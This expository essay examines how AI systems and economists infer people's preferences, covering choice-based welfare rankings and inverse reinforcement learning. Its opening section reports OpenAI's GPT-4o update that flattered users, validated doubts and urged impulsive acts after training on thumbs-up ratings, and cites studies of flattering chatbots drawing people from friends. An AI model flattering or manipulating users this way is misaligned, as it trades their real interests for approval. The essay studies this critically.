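Companies train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, a reward signal scores them, and the company adjusts the model to produce high-scoring replies more often. If the scores come from users' ratings, anything that raises those ratings becomes more common, whether or not it helps the users.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

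Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, so the company relied on their response and released the update. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. This account comes from the company's own early assessment, and the update included several changes, so the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may not have been the only cause of the problem.

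Users' ratings do not always favour flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human judgments of the kind developers use in training. People preferred the more agreeable of two replies more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and much of this preference came from cases where the user was right. But when users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, had made a wrong moral claim, the difference was 23.4 points. In the collection with the smallest overall difference, which developers had designed to capture diverse values, people preferred the less agreeable reply to such claims by 2.3 points. So whether training on approval teaches flattery depends a great deal on who gives the approval and what they are asked to judge.

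There may also be a limit to how much flattery people want. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, likewise found that extra flattery did not raise a chatbot's ratings. But when they told a model to put accuracy first, users found it less respectful and less satisfying than the ordinary version, although it was much more accurate under pressure (82% against 60%). A company that follows ratings may therefore have no reason to make its chatbot either more or less flattering than it is now.

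It might do better by changing the chatbot's manners. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, took human replies that told someone they were in the wrong and rewrote them to acknowledge the person's point of view, without changing the verdict. Readers rated the new versions 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale, even though the replies were no more agreeable about the facts. The rewriting also raised the replies' scores on several common measures of sycophancy, so a developer who trained against those measures could end up with a model that was merely rude. (Cheng and colleagues used a different measure, which counts whether the reply endorses the action.)

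After the withdrawal, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people enjoy at first but soon regret. It would not help the retired man, because after a year he was most satisfied with the activity that had changed him most.

The study by Ibrahim and colleagues gives some reason to take that example seriously. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. By the end, those with the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people than those with the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no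 less time with others. In a separate test, 500 people tried all three chatbots and 55% chose to continue with the flattering one, mostly because it seemed to understand them. The effects are small, and nobody knows whether they would grow over a year. But if a chatbot makes friends seem like hard work, it has partly caused people's later preference for it.

### Which changes to allow

A helper could try to avoid the problem by considering only what people wanted before the advice. The retired man would then join the choir, but the same rule would stop a teacher from introducing a bored teenager to poetry. Considering only what people want afterwards rewards the helper for changing what they want. In a 2024 paper, Micah Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining a good outcome when an AI system can influence its user's preferences. They found that each either encouraged unwanted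 influence or made the system too cautious to be useful.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that developers should accept that their systems will change what people want and try to govern how. They point out that schools and public health campaigns already change people's wants on purpose. In their view, the changes should have a sound basis in fact and be ones people endorse on reflection, with limits on manipulation. These aims are sensible, but a helper still needs a way to check whether a particular change meets them.

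The helper could ask the man before the year begins whether he would like to become someone who spends his evenings talking to an assistant. He would probably say no, but people are often bad judges of a life they haven't tried. Some who dreaded having children, for example, are later very glad they had them. If the helper asks him after the year instead, he will say yes, but the year of chatting may be the reason.

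In 1991 the philosopher John Christman suggested judging a desire by whether the person would have resisted the process that formed it, had they paid attention to that process. This works well for the fox, which would be unlikely to accept its own reasoning if it noticed it. The test might also work for flattery, if people knew they were being flattered. Someone who thinks a chatbot is being objective can't object to its flattery, and participants who were told that a reply came from an AI were not told that it would have taken their side whatever they had done.

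A helper could therefore explain to the man how the company trained the assistant, and have somebody else ask the question after he has spent a month without the assistant. If he no longer misses the chats, he had probably just adapted to them, like the man who preferred whichever place he lived in. If he does miss them, the answer is less clear, since people who give up smoking also miss cigarettes. And if the company uses his answers to train the next assistant, it will reward whatever makes people say yes.

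## Ranking options when a person's choices conflict

A helper may ask at a sensible time, explain everything relevant and still get conflicting answers. Joe has lunch in a canteen that serves cake, fruit and soup. He takes cake when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when that is at the front. He never takes soup if cake or fruit is available. He knows all three dishes well and regrets none of his lunches, so there is no obvious reason to call either choice a mistake.

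*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a way to advise someone like Joe without first deciding which of his choices to trust. The helper takes all of his choices into account and draws only the conclusions that none of them contradicts.

### Never chosen when the other is there

In their scheme a choice situation consists of a menu, X, and a frame, d. The frame covers anything about how or when people choose that may change what they pick without changing what they get. C(X, d) is whatever the person picks from that menu in that frame. An option x is unambiguously chosen over y, written x P* y, if

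y is not in C(X, d) for any situation (X, d) in which x and y are both on the menu.

Cake ranks above soup even though Joe doesn't always take cake, because he never takes soup when cake is available. Fruit ranks above soup for the same reason. Neither cake nor fruit ranks above the other, because he sometimes takes each when he could have the other. By the standard of his own choices, the canteen manager would make Joe worse off by giving him soup instead of cake or fruit, but can't tell which of those two to give him.

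The helper has to decide which conditions belong to the frame and which to the option. If "cake at the front" and "cake at the back" counted as different dishes, Joe's choices would not conflict, but they would be useless to anyone bringing lunch to his desk. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim, 2008) suggests asking whether a condition would stay the same if somebody else made the choice. A red car is red whoever orders it, so colour belongs to the car. Joe's hunger when he orders belongs to the frame, while his hunger when he eats is part of what he gets.

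### Why the ranking has no cycles

Suppose that P* went in a circle, with tea above coffee, coffee above cocoa and cocoa above tea. If all three were on one menu, tea would rule out coffee, coffee would rule out cocoa and cocoa would rule out tea, so the person couldn't choose any of them. But people always choose something (if they can walk away, "nothing" is one of the options), so the circle is impossible. The same argument works for a circle of any length.

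The argument depends on what the person chooses when all three drinks are available. If she takes tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa, and cocoa over tea, a helper who has seen only those choices has no reason to recommend any of the drinks. But if she also takes tea when all three are available, neither tea nor cocoa now ranks above the other, because she has chosen each when the other was available. Tea is then the only drink with nothing ranked above it, so the helper can recommend it from all three, but has no recommendation when only tea and cocoa are available.

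Bernheim proved in 2016 that P* is the only ranking that meets three conditions. It has no cycles. It ranks x above y whenever the person never picks y with x available. And it never implies that the person could have done better than an option they picked, if the helper has accepted that choice as evidence. A ranking that put cake above fruit would break the third condition, because Joe has taken fruit with cake on the counter. In general, the third condition prevents a ranking from putting x above y unless P* does too, and the second requires it to include every pair that P* ranks. A helper who thinks that Joe was wrong to take the fruit should exclude that choice from the evidence at the start and explain why.

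### Advice with gaps in it

A ranking with gaps can still support much advice. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a 1990 experiment in which students who had just received a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to give it back. Students choosing between a mug and money typically valued the mug at $3.12. If one student gave both answers, and the helper had no reason to discard either, the mug would be worth somewhere between $3.12 and $7.12 to that student. The helper could advise selling it for $10 and keeping it if the best offer was $2, but would have no advice about an offer of $5.

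Many more workers save for retirement when their employer enrols them automatically, and they behave as if opting out were extremely burdensome. Bernheim reports a 2015 study in which the best default depended surprisingly little on whether that burden was real or only a sign of procrastination. This was because only people who opt out bear the burden, and it seemed to be small for most of those who did.

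However, a helper should not treat a gap in the ranking as a tie. Suppose Joe would pay up to 60p extra to have cake instead of fruit when the cake is at the front, and up to 20p extra to have fruit instead of cake when the fruit is at the front. The manager gives him fruit and 10p, then swaps both for cake, then swaps the cake for fruit. Neither swap gives him an option that ranks below the one he had. But he ends up with only fruit, and he would always choose fruit and 10p over fruit alone. A helper who makes several changes therefore needs to compare the result with the starting point, as well as checking each step.

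### Discarding suspect choices

Suppose the manager learns that a pillar hides the fruit from Joe whenever the cake is at the front. On those days Joe was choosing from a shorter menu than the manager thought, so the fact that he took cake is no evidence that he would pass over fruit. Discarding choices can't remove a comparison the helper could already make, as long as the remaining choices still cover every menu, and it may make new comparisons possible. Here it lets the manager rank cake and fruit, but the ranking depends entirely on which choices are discarded.

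| Choices the manager discards | Ranking |
|---|---|
| None | Cake and fruit above soup, no ranking between them |
| Those with cake at the front | Fruit, then cake, then soup |
| Those with fruit at the front | Cake, then fruit, then soup |

Bernheim and Rangel would mainly discard choices in which the person misunderstood the options, which a helper can identify with the tests of understanding described earlier. This leaves in some choices that almost everybody would want to discard. Suppose a woman can have £1,000 at retirement in an account that allows early withdrawals, or £900 in one that doesn't. She knows she would withdraw the money early from the first account, so she takes the £900. She understood both options, but unless the helper discards this choice, P* does not rank £1,000 at retirement above £900, because she chose the £900 when the £1,000 was available.

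Bernheim discusses a case with this structure and suggests keeping only choices that people have no later chance to change. That restores the ranking of £1,000 over £900. But the reason for discarding her choice is no longer that she made a mistake, so discarding it needs another justification.

A helper could ask people which of their conflicting choices should count. Consider a woman who plans on Monday to go to bed at eleven, but scrolls until midnight on Tuesday. If she answers in advance, she is as far from the temptation as she was on Monday, and will probably side with her plan. Bernheim points out that such an answer is just one more choice, and that treating it as decisive assumes that distance from temptation improves judgment.

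Economists can also discard choices too easily. Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft found that shoppers bought less when the shelf price included sales tax than when the shop added the tax at the till. They treated the purchases made without the tax on the label as mistakes, although their own survey showed that shoppers knew about the tax. Bernheim objects that the label may have changed what shoppers cared about at that moment, for instance by making them think about handing money to the government. The conflict between the two sets of purchases doesn't by itself show that either set was wrong.

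### Solving for the preference behind the choices

Many economists would rather rank cake and fruit by assuming how people choose and working back to what they prefer. Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant modelled people whose choices from a list, such as the names on a ballot, depend on its order as well as on their preferences. In a model by Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti, people first rule out whole categories of options for psychological reasons and then choose the option they prefer from those left. A diner in a hurry might rule out everything hot and choose cake, though she prefers soup. An observer who knew about the first step would not conclude that she prefers cake to soup.

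For Joe, the simplest model of this kind says that being at the front adds a fixed amount b to how attractive a dish seems. Let v be how much he really values each dish, in pence. What he would pay then gives two equations:

v(cake) + b − v(fruit) = 60

v(fruit) + b − v(cake) = 20.

Adding the equations gives 2b = 80, so b is 40 and Joe values the cake 20p more than the fruit. The manager can now rank the two options, which P* left unranked.

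But this answer assumes that being at the front of the counter helps both dishes equally. Perhaps fresh icing is harder to resist up close, while an apple is no more tempting. If being at the front adds 80p to the cake's value and nothing to the fruit's, both equations still hold, but Joe values the fruit 20p more than the cake.

People who agree on the formula can still disagree about which part of it is the preference. For the woman with the phone, an hour of scrolling brought pleasure worth 6 and tiredness worth −8 the next day, and she halved the weight of every later day. Economists usually treat the halving as her error, so the hour is really worth −2 and she should go to bed. Bernheim points out that one could instead say that each day really matters half as much as the day before it, and that she worries too much about the distant future. The hour is then worth 6 − 0.5 × 8 = 2 on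 Tuesday and 0.5 × 6 − 0.25 × 8 = 1 on Monday, so the mistake was Monday's plan to skip it.

Both interpretations predict the same choices. The second is harder to believe because it implies that a day next week hardly matters. But that is a judgment about how people ought to value their time, and we cannot infer it from her choices. Bernheim suspects that economists who favour the long view may be successful workaholics who think everyone else should be more like them.

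In 2020 Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck published a method that assumes less, by looking at a whole population. Suppose 70% of customers take cake when it is at the front, and 40% take it when the fruit is. If moving a dish to the front never puts anyone off it, then 40% take cake either way, 30% take fruit either way, and the other 30% take whatever is at the front. Among the customers whose choices don't depend on the layout, about 57% prefer cake. If those who follow the layout have the same tastes, that is also the share of all customers who prefer cake. Without that assumption, the share could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. This might be enough to help the manager arrange the counter, but Joe is one of the people who follow the layout, so it doesn't show which dish he prefers.

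Better data may show only that a person has no single preference. In their 2026 study of noisy choices, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues could usually rule out stable preferences when they had both people's choices and the prices those same people put on the options, and made some assumptions about tastes and errors. A helper who learns that a client favors one option when choosing and another when pricing still has to decide which preference to follow.

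### A perfect reasoner in the canteen

All these methods assume that Joe has a preference between cake and fruit that does not depend on the layout. Infante and colleagues argue that he may have no such preference. They mainly criticise the work of Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who made the canteen example famous by using it to argue for nudging people towards better choices. Sunstein and Thaler want to make people better off by their own judgment, which they take to mean giving people what they would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited intelligence and perfect self-control.

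Infante and colleagues think this approach treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has a complete and consistent ranking of everything, and the shell causes errors by giving it bad information and failing to carry out its decisions. Psychologists can explain why Joe notices the dish at the front, but nobody has described the mental process by which the inner agent forms its ranking.

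To test the idea, they imagine SuperReasoner, who has the intelligence of Einstein, the memory of a supercomputer and the self-control of Gandhi, and who knows every published fact. He is otherwise just like Joe, with the same feelings. They ask whether the position of the cake would make any difference to him.

The order of the dishes might still affect SuperReasoner's choice. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he can't calculate how much enjoyment a given amount of health is worth. If his reasons don't settle the choice, he will still feel drawn to whichever dish is at the front, as Joe does, and he makes no error by taking it. He could toss a coin instead, but that wouldn't reveal a preference either. If someone insisted that a rational person must have a fixed ranking, he could make one up, but it would be strange to say that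 Joe had held that ranking all along.

A defender of the inner agent might say it is the slow, reflective thinking that some psychologists distinguish from fast, automatic thinking. Infante and colleagues reply that slow thinking probably evolved later, to support fast thinking, so we can't assume it can rank everything by itself.

The thought experiment shows that removing errors may not be enough to produce a ranking. That is all the critics need, even if people sometimes have hidden preferences. Infante and colleagues accept that the thought experiment has much less force where the right answer is obvious. Some households pay more than they need to for the same electricity because the tariffs are confusing, and it is reasonable to call that a mistake. It is also reasonable to say that the woman who misjudged a fair coin made a mistake, since nobody doubts that she would rather have more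 money.

They also allow a more modest use of models. A doctor may have to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier answers to a survey conflict. Correcting those answers to fit expected utility gives the doctor a basis for choosing. Similarly, an economist mapping unemployment may assign a single address to a person with two homes. Neither should claim to have discovered a truth that the person had missed.

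### What Bernheim concedes and defends

Bernheim largely agrees about the inner agent. The 2016 paper treats "true preferences" as a fiction that may be useful for predicting behaviour. Bernheim describes being worried about money, pleased by a success at work, enjoying a glass of wine and itching from a mosquito bite, all at once, without any overall feeling of how things are going. People add up these feelings only when they have to choose or answer a question, and they may weight them differently each time. If Joe does this, there is no hidden fact about whether he prefers cake, so a criterion should leave cake and fruit unranked.

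So the critique does not apply to the rule for combining choices. Robert Sugden, one of the three critics, grants this in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* and says it was unfair to call the rule "rather unhelpful". The remaining dispute is about discarding choices, because a helper who sets a choice aside as a mistake seems to rely on what the person would have chosen by reasoning correctly.

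This is harmless in an easy case. Bernheim imagines a woman choosing between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She has looked inside both, but she misremembers and takes the yellow box, expecting bananas. If she would have taken the red box after another look, a helper should give her the red box. Sugden doesn't object to that. The helper needs to know only that she was wrong about what was in the box and which box she picks when she remembers correctly.

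They disagree about a harder case, from an experiment on financial education by Sandro Ambuehl, Bernheim and Annamaria Lusardi. People said how much they would pay now for an investment described in two ways. One description was $10 growing at 6% a day for 15 days. The other was simply $24 in 15 days, which is the same thing to within a few cents. Suppose a woman would pay $12 under the first description and $16 under the second, and a test shows that she doesn't understand compound interest. The researchers would discard the $12. If the price were $14, she would turn down the first version and lose $2 by the standard of her other answer. (By this measure, their main course on compound interest taught people a good deal about the subject but did not improve their decisions overall.)

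Sugden objects that a final sum and a rate of return are two ways of describing the same investment, and that neither is more correct. The woman may not have been trying to work out the final sum. If she wasn't, failing a test on compound interest doesn't show that she got anything wrong, and the researchers have mistaken their own way of thinking about money for hers.

Bernheim answered in 2021 that she cares about how much she pays and how much she gets back, and that one can check which description leaves her uninformed. Someone who has read only the rate may be willing to pay to learn the final sum, while someone who knows the final sum may be unwilling to pay anything to learn the rate.

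This seems to be a good reply, because it lets the woman show which fact she was missing instead of relying on financial theory to identify it. It also makes the decision to discard her $12 depend on evidence that could instead support keeping it. A man deciding whether to invest or pay off a loan at 5% might want to know the rate more than the sum.

In *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics* (2021), Thoma goes further in defending Bernheim and Rangel. As Sugden reports the argument, a helper can look for the preferences people would reach by ideal, well-informed reasoning from the interests they have now. Sugden replies that people's sense of what matters to them may shift with context as much as their choice of lunch does. If that is right, ideal reasoning could start from Joe's concern for his health on one day and his love of icing on the next, and reach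 different conclusions. But this is a problem only for a helper who uses such reasoning to fill every gap in the ranking. A helper who uses it only to correct factual errors can tell the woman what is in the yellow box without taking a view on how much she ought to like pears.

The critics seem to be right about models in which only an assumption supports the conclusion that Joe prefers cake to fruit, or fruit to cake. But they have not shown that a helper is wrong to set aside a choice when there is separate evidence that the person misunderstood it. In the investment case, the helper may not need to set aside any choice, since a bank could print both the rate and the final sum. If the woman saw both and still offered $12 on some days and $16 on others, the helper could tell her to buy at $11 and not at $17, but would have to let her decide at the prices in between.

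## Inferring goals from behaviour when rationality is unknown

Computer scientists who want machines to help people face the same problem as the canteen manager. Their standard method, inverse reinforcement learning, uses a record of what someone did to infer a reward function, which assigns a number to how good each outcome is for that person. (Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds behaviour that scores well on it.) Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published one of the first papers on inverse reinforcement learning in 2000.

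A machine that only copies a driver repeats the driver's mistakes and is little use on a road the driver has never taken, whereas one that has correctly inferred the driver's destination can plan its own route. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, point out that a wrong reward function may do no harm if the aim is only to imitate someone well. The error matters a great deal if the aim is to find out what the person wants.

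### The noisy-choice model

To work backwards from choices, a program needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is that people tend to pick the better option but sometimes slip, and slip more often when the options are close:

probability of an action ∝ exp(β × value of the action).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and exp is the exponential function. An action's value includes any later gains the person can expect from it. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option, and is unrelated to the β for present bias. If cake is worth 1 more than fruit, someone with β = 0 picks cake half the time, someone with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time, and someone with β = 5 picks it more than 99% of the time.

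Suppose Ruth, another customer at the canteen, takes cake at 60% of her lunches and fruit at the rest. Her odds of taking cake are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and the natural logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.41. If we set β to 1, the model implies that cake is worth about 0.41 more to her than fruit.

But the sight of cake may also tempt her, in the sense of making her more likely to take it without making it any better for her. Then all that the 60% tells us is that

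extra liking for cake + temptation = 0.41.

| Extra liking for cake | Temptation | How often she takes cake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 0 | 60% |
| 0 | 0.41 | 60% |
| −1 | 1.41 | 60% |

A helper should bring her cake if the top row is right and fruit if the bottom row is. Watching another thousand lunches might show that the true figure is 59% or 61%, but it would not show which row is right.

The same thing happens with anything else the model leaves out. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a 2026 review of research on how people choose routes, warns that a learned reward can absorb a person's beliefs and constraints. A cyclist who avoids a bridge because she wrongly thinks it is closed will seem to dislike the bridge.

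A different kind of observation can help. Suppose that when Ruth orders lunch a day ahead, she picks cake only 40% of the time, which gives log-odds of −0.41. If temptation affects her only when she can see the food, she likes fruit better by 0.41, and temptation must add 0.81 to the log-odds of her choosing cake at the counter. But these figures depend on that assumption, and she might instead like cake better and enjoy feeling virtuous when she orders fruit for tomorrow.

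### Any behaviour fits any goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a program could learn about a person's preferences without any assumptions about how people make decisions. To make the task as easy as possible, they supposed that the program already has an accurate model of the world and a complete list of what the person would do in every situation, which they call the person's policy.

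They then split the person into two parts. One is the reward function. The other is a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skill, biases and blunders. So

planner(reward function) = policy.

The program is given the policy and has to infer the planner and the reward function that produced it. Many different pairs could produce the same policy, just as many pairs of numbers add up to 12.

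Take Joe, who eats whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the counter. At least three explanations fit everything he does.

| Planner | Reward function | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever Joe would do, 0 for anything else | Leave him alone, because he always gets what he wants |
| Always takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever Joe would do, 0 for anything else | Stop him, because he always does the worst thing |
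| Ignores the reward and does what Joe would do | 0 for everything | Anything, because nothing matters to him |

Every possible reward function fits Joe's behaviour when paired with a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward. This includes a reward function that gives the highest reward for eating the napkins, so his behaviour is no evidence against his wanting to eat them.

This leaves a helper with no safe course of action. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about the loss from acting on the wrong reward function. It implies that, whatever the helper does, the loss is at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

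Researchers already knew that behaviour leaves some doubt about rewards, but the kinds they had identified are less serious. For example, doubling every reward changes neither what a perfectly rational person does nor what a helper should recommend. Watching such a person in enough different environments can remove much of the remaining doubt. This doesn't help when the person's rationality is unknown, because a planner that ignores rewards can match their behaviour in every environment.

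### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Many theories often fit the same data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. Infinitely many curves pass through ten points that lie on a straight line, but most people would draw the line. One might hope the same preference would rule out the absurd explanations of Joe's behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest program for Joe's policy has 1,000,000 characters. The argument then has three steps:

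1. Any program that writes out a planner and a reward function becomes a program for the policy if we add an instruction to apply one to the other. If that takes 50 characters, no explanation that fits can be shorter than 999,950 characters.
2. We can build each absurd explanation from the policy with a short instruction, such as "give 1 for doing this and 0 for anything else". If that also takes about 50 characters, the absurd explanations need at most 1,000,050, so they are almost as short as any explanation could be.
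3. A realistic explanation has to contain more than the policy, because it also has to specify which of Joe's choices are mistakes and how bad they are.

The last step is a conjecture, which the paper supports with several kinds of evidence. People's judgments about what is rational differ between cultures and between individuals, and one person's judgments can change with the order of the questions. So a realistic explanation has to include many details that the behaviour does not determine. Even a well-known bias is complicated to describe in full. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

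Even if the shortest description of Joe's behaviour is a description of the goals and biases that really produce it, the realistic explanation would only be about as short as the absurd ones, so simplicity could not decide between them. There is a further problem either way. Putting a minus sign in front of both the goals and the biases in the realistic explanation gives a new explanation, in which Joe wants to be ill, poor and friendless but is extremely bad at achieving this. It predicts exactly the same behaviour and is only a few characters longer.

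The result depends on the programming language, since somebody could design one in which the true explanation is a single character. But they would already have to know that explanation to do so. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the absurd explanations either.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a program needs normative assumptions to infer people's goals from their behaviour. These are assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, and they favour one explanation over another when both predict the same behaviour. Observing the behaviour cannot provide them. For example, the economists who inferred the gambler's fallacy from a woman's bets assumed that she valued a dollar equally whichever way the coin landed.

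The theorem matters even though nobody would take the napkins seriously. A very weak assumption, such as that people usually do better by their own standards than they would by acting at random, rules out the explanation that the man wants to be miserable and is bad at it. But it doesn't help with Ruth, because all three rows of her table describe an ordinary person and still imply different answers about what to bring her for lunch.

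### What people assume about each other

People do seem able to infer one another's goals, and they often agree about what those goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share normative assumptions. One way to identify these assumptions is to build plausible ones into a program and compare its judgments with people's.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses the example of a small imaginary town with two branches of a donut shop, a noodle shop and a vegetarian cafe. Alice takes the shortest route to the cafe, but just before she gets there she passes a donut shop and goes into it instead. Beth takes a longer route to the cafe that bypasses the donut shop.

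The program used the noisy-choice model but allowed for two kinds of error. People might have false beliefs, such as thinking a closed shop was open. They might also give extra weight to immediate rewards, like someone who plans to sleep at eleven but scrolls until midnight.

If Alice knows about all the shops, the program can explain her walk in two ways. She may be choosing very erratically, or she may prefer the cafe, which is why she set off towards it, but not strongly enough to resist a donut at close range. Beth may be avoiding temptation. If the noodle shop is closed, Beth may instead have wanted noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the cafe.

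People gave much the same explanations. When 120 people read about walkers who knew the town and had gone to the cafe before, they gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Other people, who knew nothing about the walkers and wrote their own explanations, more often mentioned false beliefs or a preference for one branch of the donut shop. The program and the people agreed on the three most plausible explanations for each walk.

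In the last experiment, 50 people saw someone go to the donut shop twice and the cafe once, by Beth's route. A program that ignored temptation inferred that this person preferred donuts. The program that allowed for it calculated a 59% chance that they preferred the cafe, and 54% of the 50 people thought they did.

This is a good demonstration that a program can make the kind of allowances people make, but weaker evidence that the allowances are correct. A 54% majority among 50 people could easily be chance, and the walkers were imaginary, so nobody could ask them what they wanted. Evans and colleagues hope to find a better standard than human judgment. The theorem also still applies to their program, because they decided in advance which errors it could consider.

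We could also make an assumption about what people say after they choose. Suppose Ruth often says "I should have had the fruit" after eating cake and never regrets eating fruit. If we assume that such remarks are sincere and correct, we can conclude that she likes fruit better, which her choices alone could not show. The temptation in her table must then be more than 0.41.

But we cannot always assume that people's reactions to an outcome show what they value. Someone who unwraps a hideous jumper in front of the aunt who knitted it will say it is lovely. Someone who stayed up scrolling might regret it once the pleasure is over, even if it was worth doing. A program that infers values from these reactions therefore needs rules for when they are informative, which depends on manners, company and timing. The more exceptions we write in, the closer we come to describing by hand what people value.

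### How mistakes can reveal more than good choices

A person who sometimes makes mistakes can be easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one, because how often she makes them shows how strong her preference is. Suppose Ruth prefers cake to fruit. If she were perfectly rational, she would always take cake, whether she liked it slightly better or adored it. If she chooses noisily with β = 1, she takes cake 60% of the time when the difference in utility is 0.41 and 95% of the time when it is 3.

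Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found the same effect with other errors. In their simulation, drivers merging into traffic differed in how much they cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged in much the same way. Among drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead, those who cared most about speed swerved off the road to overtake the car in front, while the others merged normally.

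| Steps the driver plans ahead | Information about the driver's preferences, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 7 | 0.3% |

These figures are for a program with correct information about how far ahead the driver plans. In small random environments, Chan and colleagues tested eight kinds of error, including optimism, an illusion of control and several forms of short-sightedness. With enough data, at least one level of each error, except a distorted sense of gains and losses, made the person's goals easier to infer than perfect rationality did.

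When the program wrongly treated a systematically biased person as noisy, however, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. In one case, a short-sighted person chose a nearby reward because they could not see a larger one further off. The program inferred that the larger reward was not worth much more to them than the nearby one.

More encouragingly, the program could often infer a person's goals when it was given the right kind of error, even if the size of the error was wrong. Modelling a short-sighted person as short-sighted also helped, even when the model got the form of short-sightedness slightly wrong.

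Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, got more mixed results. He simulated a dieter with an impulsive system that values a donut at 1 and a kale smoothie at 0, and a reflective system that values the donut at −1 and the smoothie at 1. Overruling the impulse takes effort, which in the main example reduces the dieter's reward by 5 times the pleasure forgone. With the donut in front of him, he gets −1 from eating it and 1 − 5 = −4 from resisting, so he eats it. When he starts further away, he walks around the donut to reach the kale.

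A program that assumed rational choice concluded that a person who ate donuts liked them, even when it had plenty of data and the correct discount rates, because under that assumption nothing else could explain why he ate them. It would therefore bring him a donut rather than nothing, which makes him worse off by his reflective standard. A program that correctly modelled him as having an impulsive system and a reflective system inferred that only the impulsive system liked donuts. Another version of this model wrongly assumed that the impulsive system does not expect the reflective system to overrule it later, and it did no better than the program that assumed rational choice.

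All these people were simulated. Chan and colleagues explain that this was partly unavoidable, because a researcher has to know a real person's goals already to check an inference about them. Peysakhovich also had to assume that the reflective system's values are the person's true ones, which is the assumption in dispute when a helper has to choose between Monday's plan and Tuesday's choice.

### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

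Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the model of a person can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. This matters because no model of a person will ever be exactly right.

For example, suppose a program infers how bright a man likes a room from his dimmer switch settings, assuming that people choose settings near the brightness they like. The man likes the room dark, but the dial sticks slightly at one bright setting, making it more likely than any other single setting. This hardly changes his behaviour overall, but if that setting is the only one in the record, the program infers that he likes bright rooms.

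Hong and colleagues regard cases like this as contrived, since the quirk has to fall on exactly the actions in the record. They also prove a more hopeful result. It requires, roughly, that making an option more rewarding never makes the person switch away from it. Then

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of the person,

where c is a positive number that depends on how choices respond to rewards. Under this condition, halving the error in the model halves the upper limit on the average squared error in the reward.

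They tested this with recordings of ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. A program that assumed expert play therefore gave a poor estimate of where they were trying to land. The estimate steadily improved as the researchers made the program's model of the players more like the real players.

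This is good news for anyone trying to build better models of people, but the task was easy in one important way, because the program only had to find a single number, the position of the pad, and nobody doubted that the players wanted to land on it. The proof also assumes that exactly one reward function fits the behaviour best, which is false if liking and temptation can trade off as they do for Ruth.

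Skalse and Abate drop this assumption and reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They also measure errors differently, counting two reward functions as close only if they rank courses of action in nearly the same way. Valuing cake at 0.001 more than fruit is numerically very close to valuing it at 0.001 less, but the two lead to opposite advice. Under their measure, the standard models are not guaranteed to give a roughly correct answer if their assumptions about how much the person discounts the future or how the world works are even slightly wrong.

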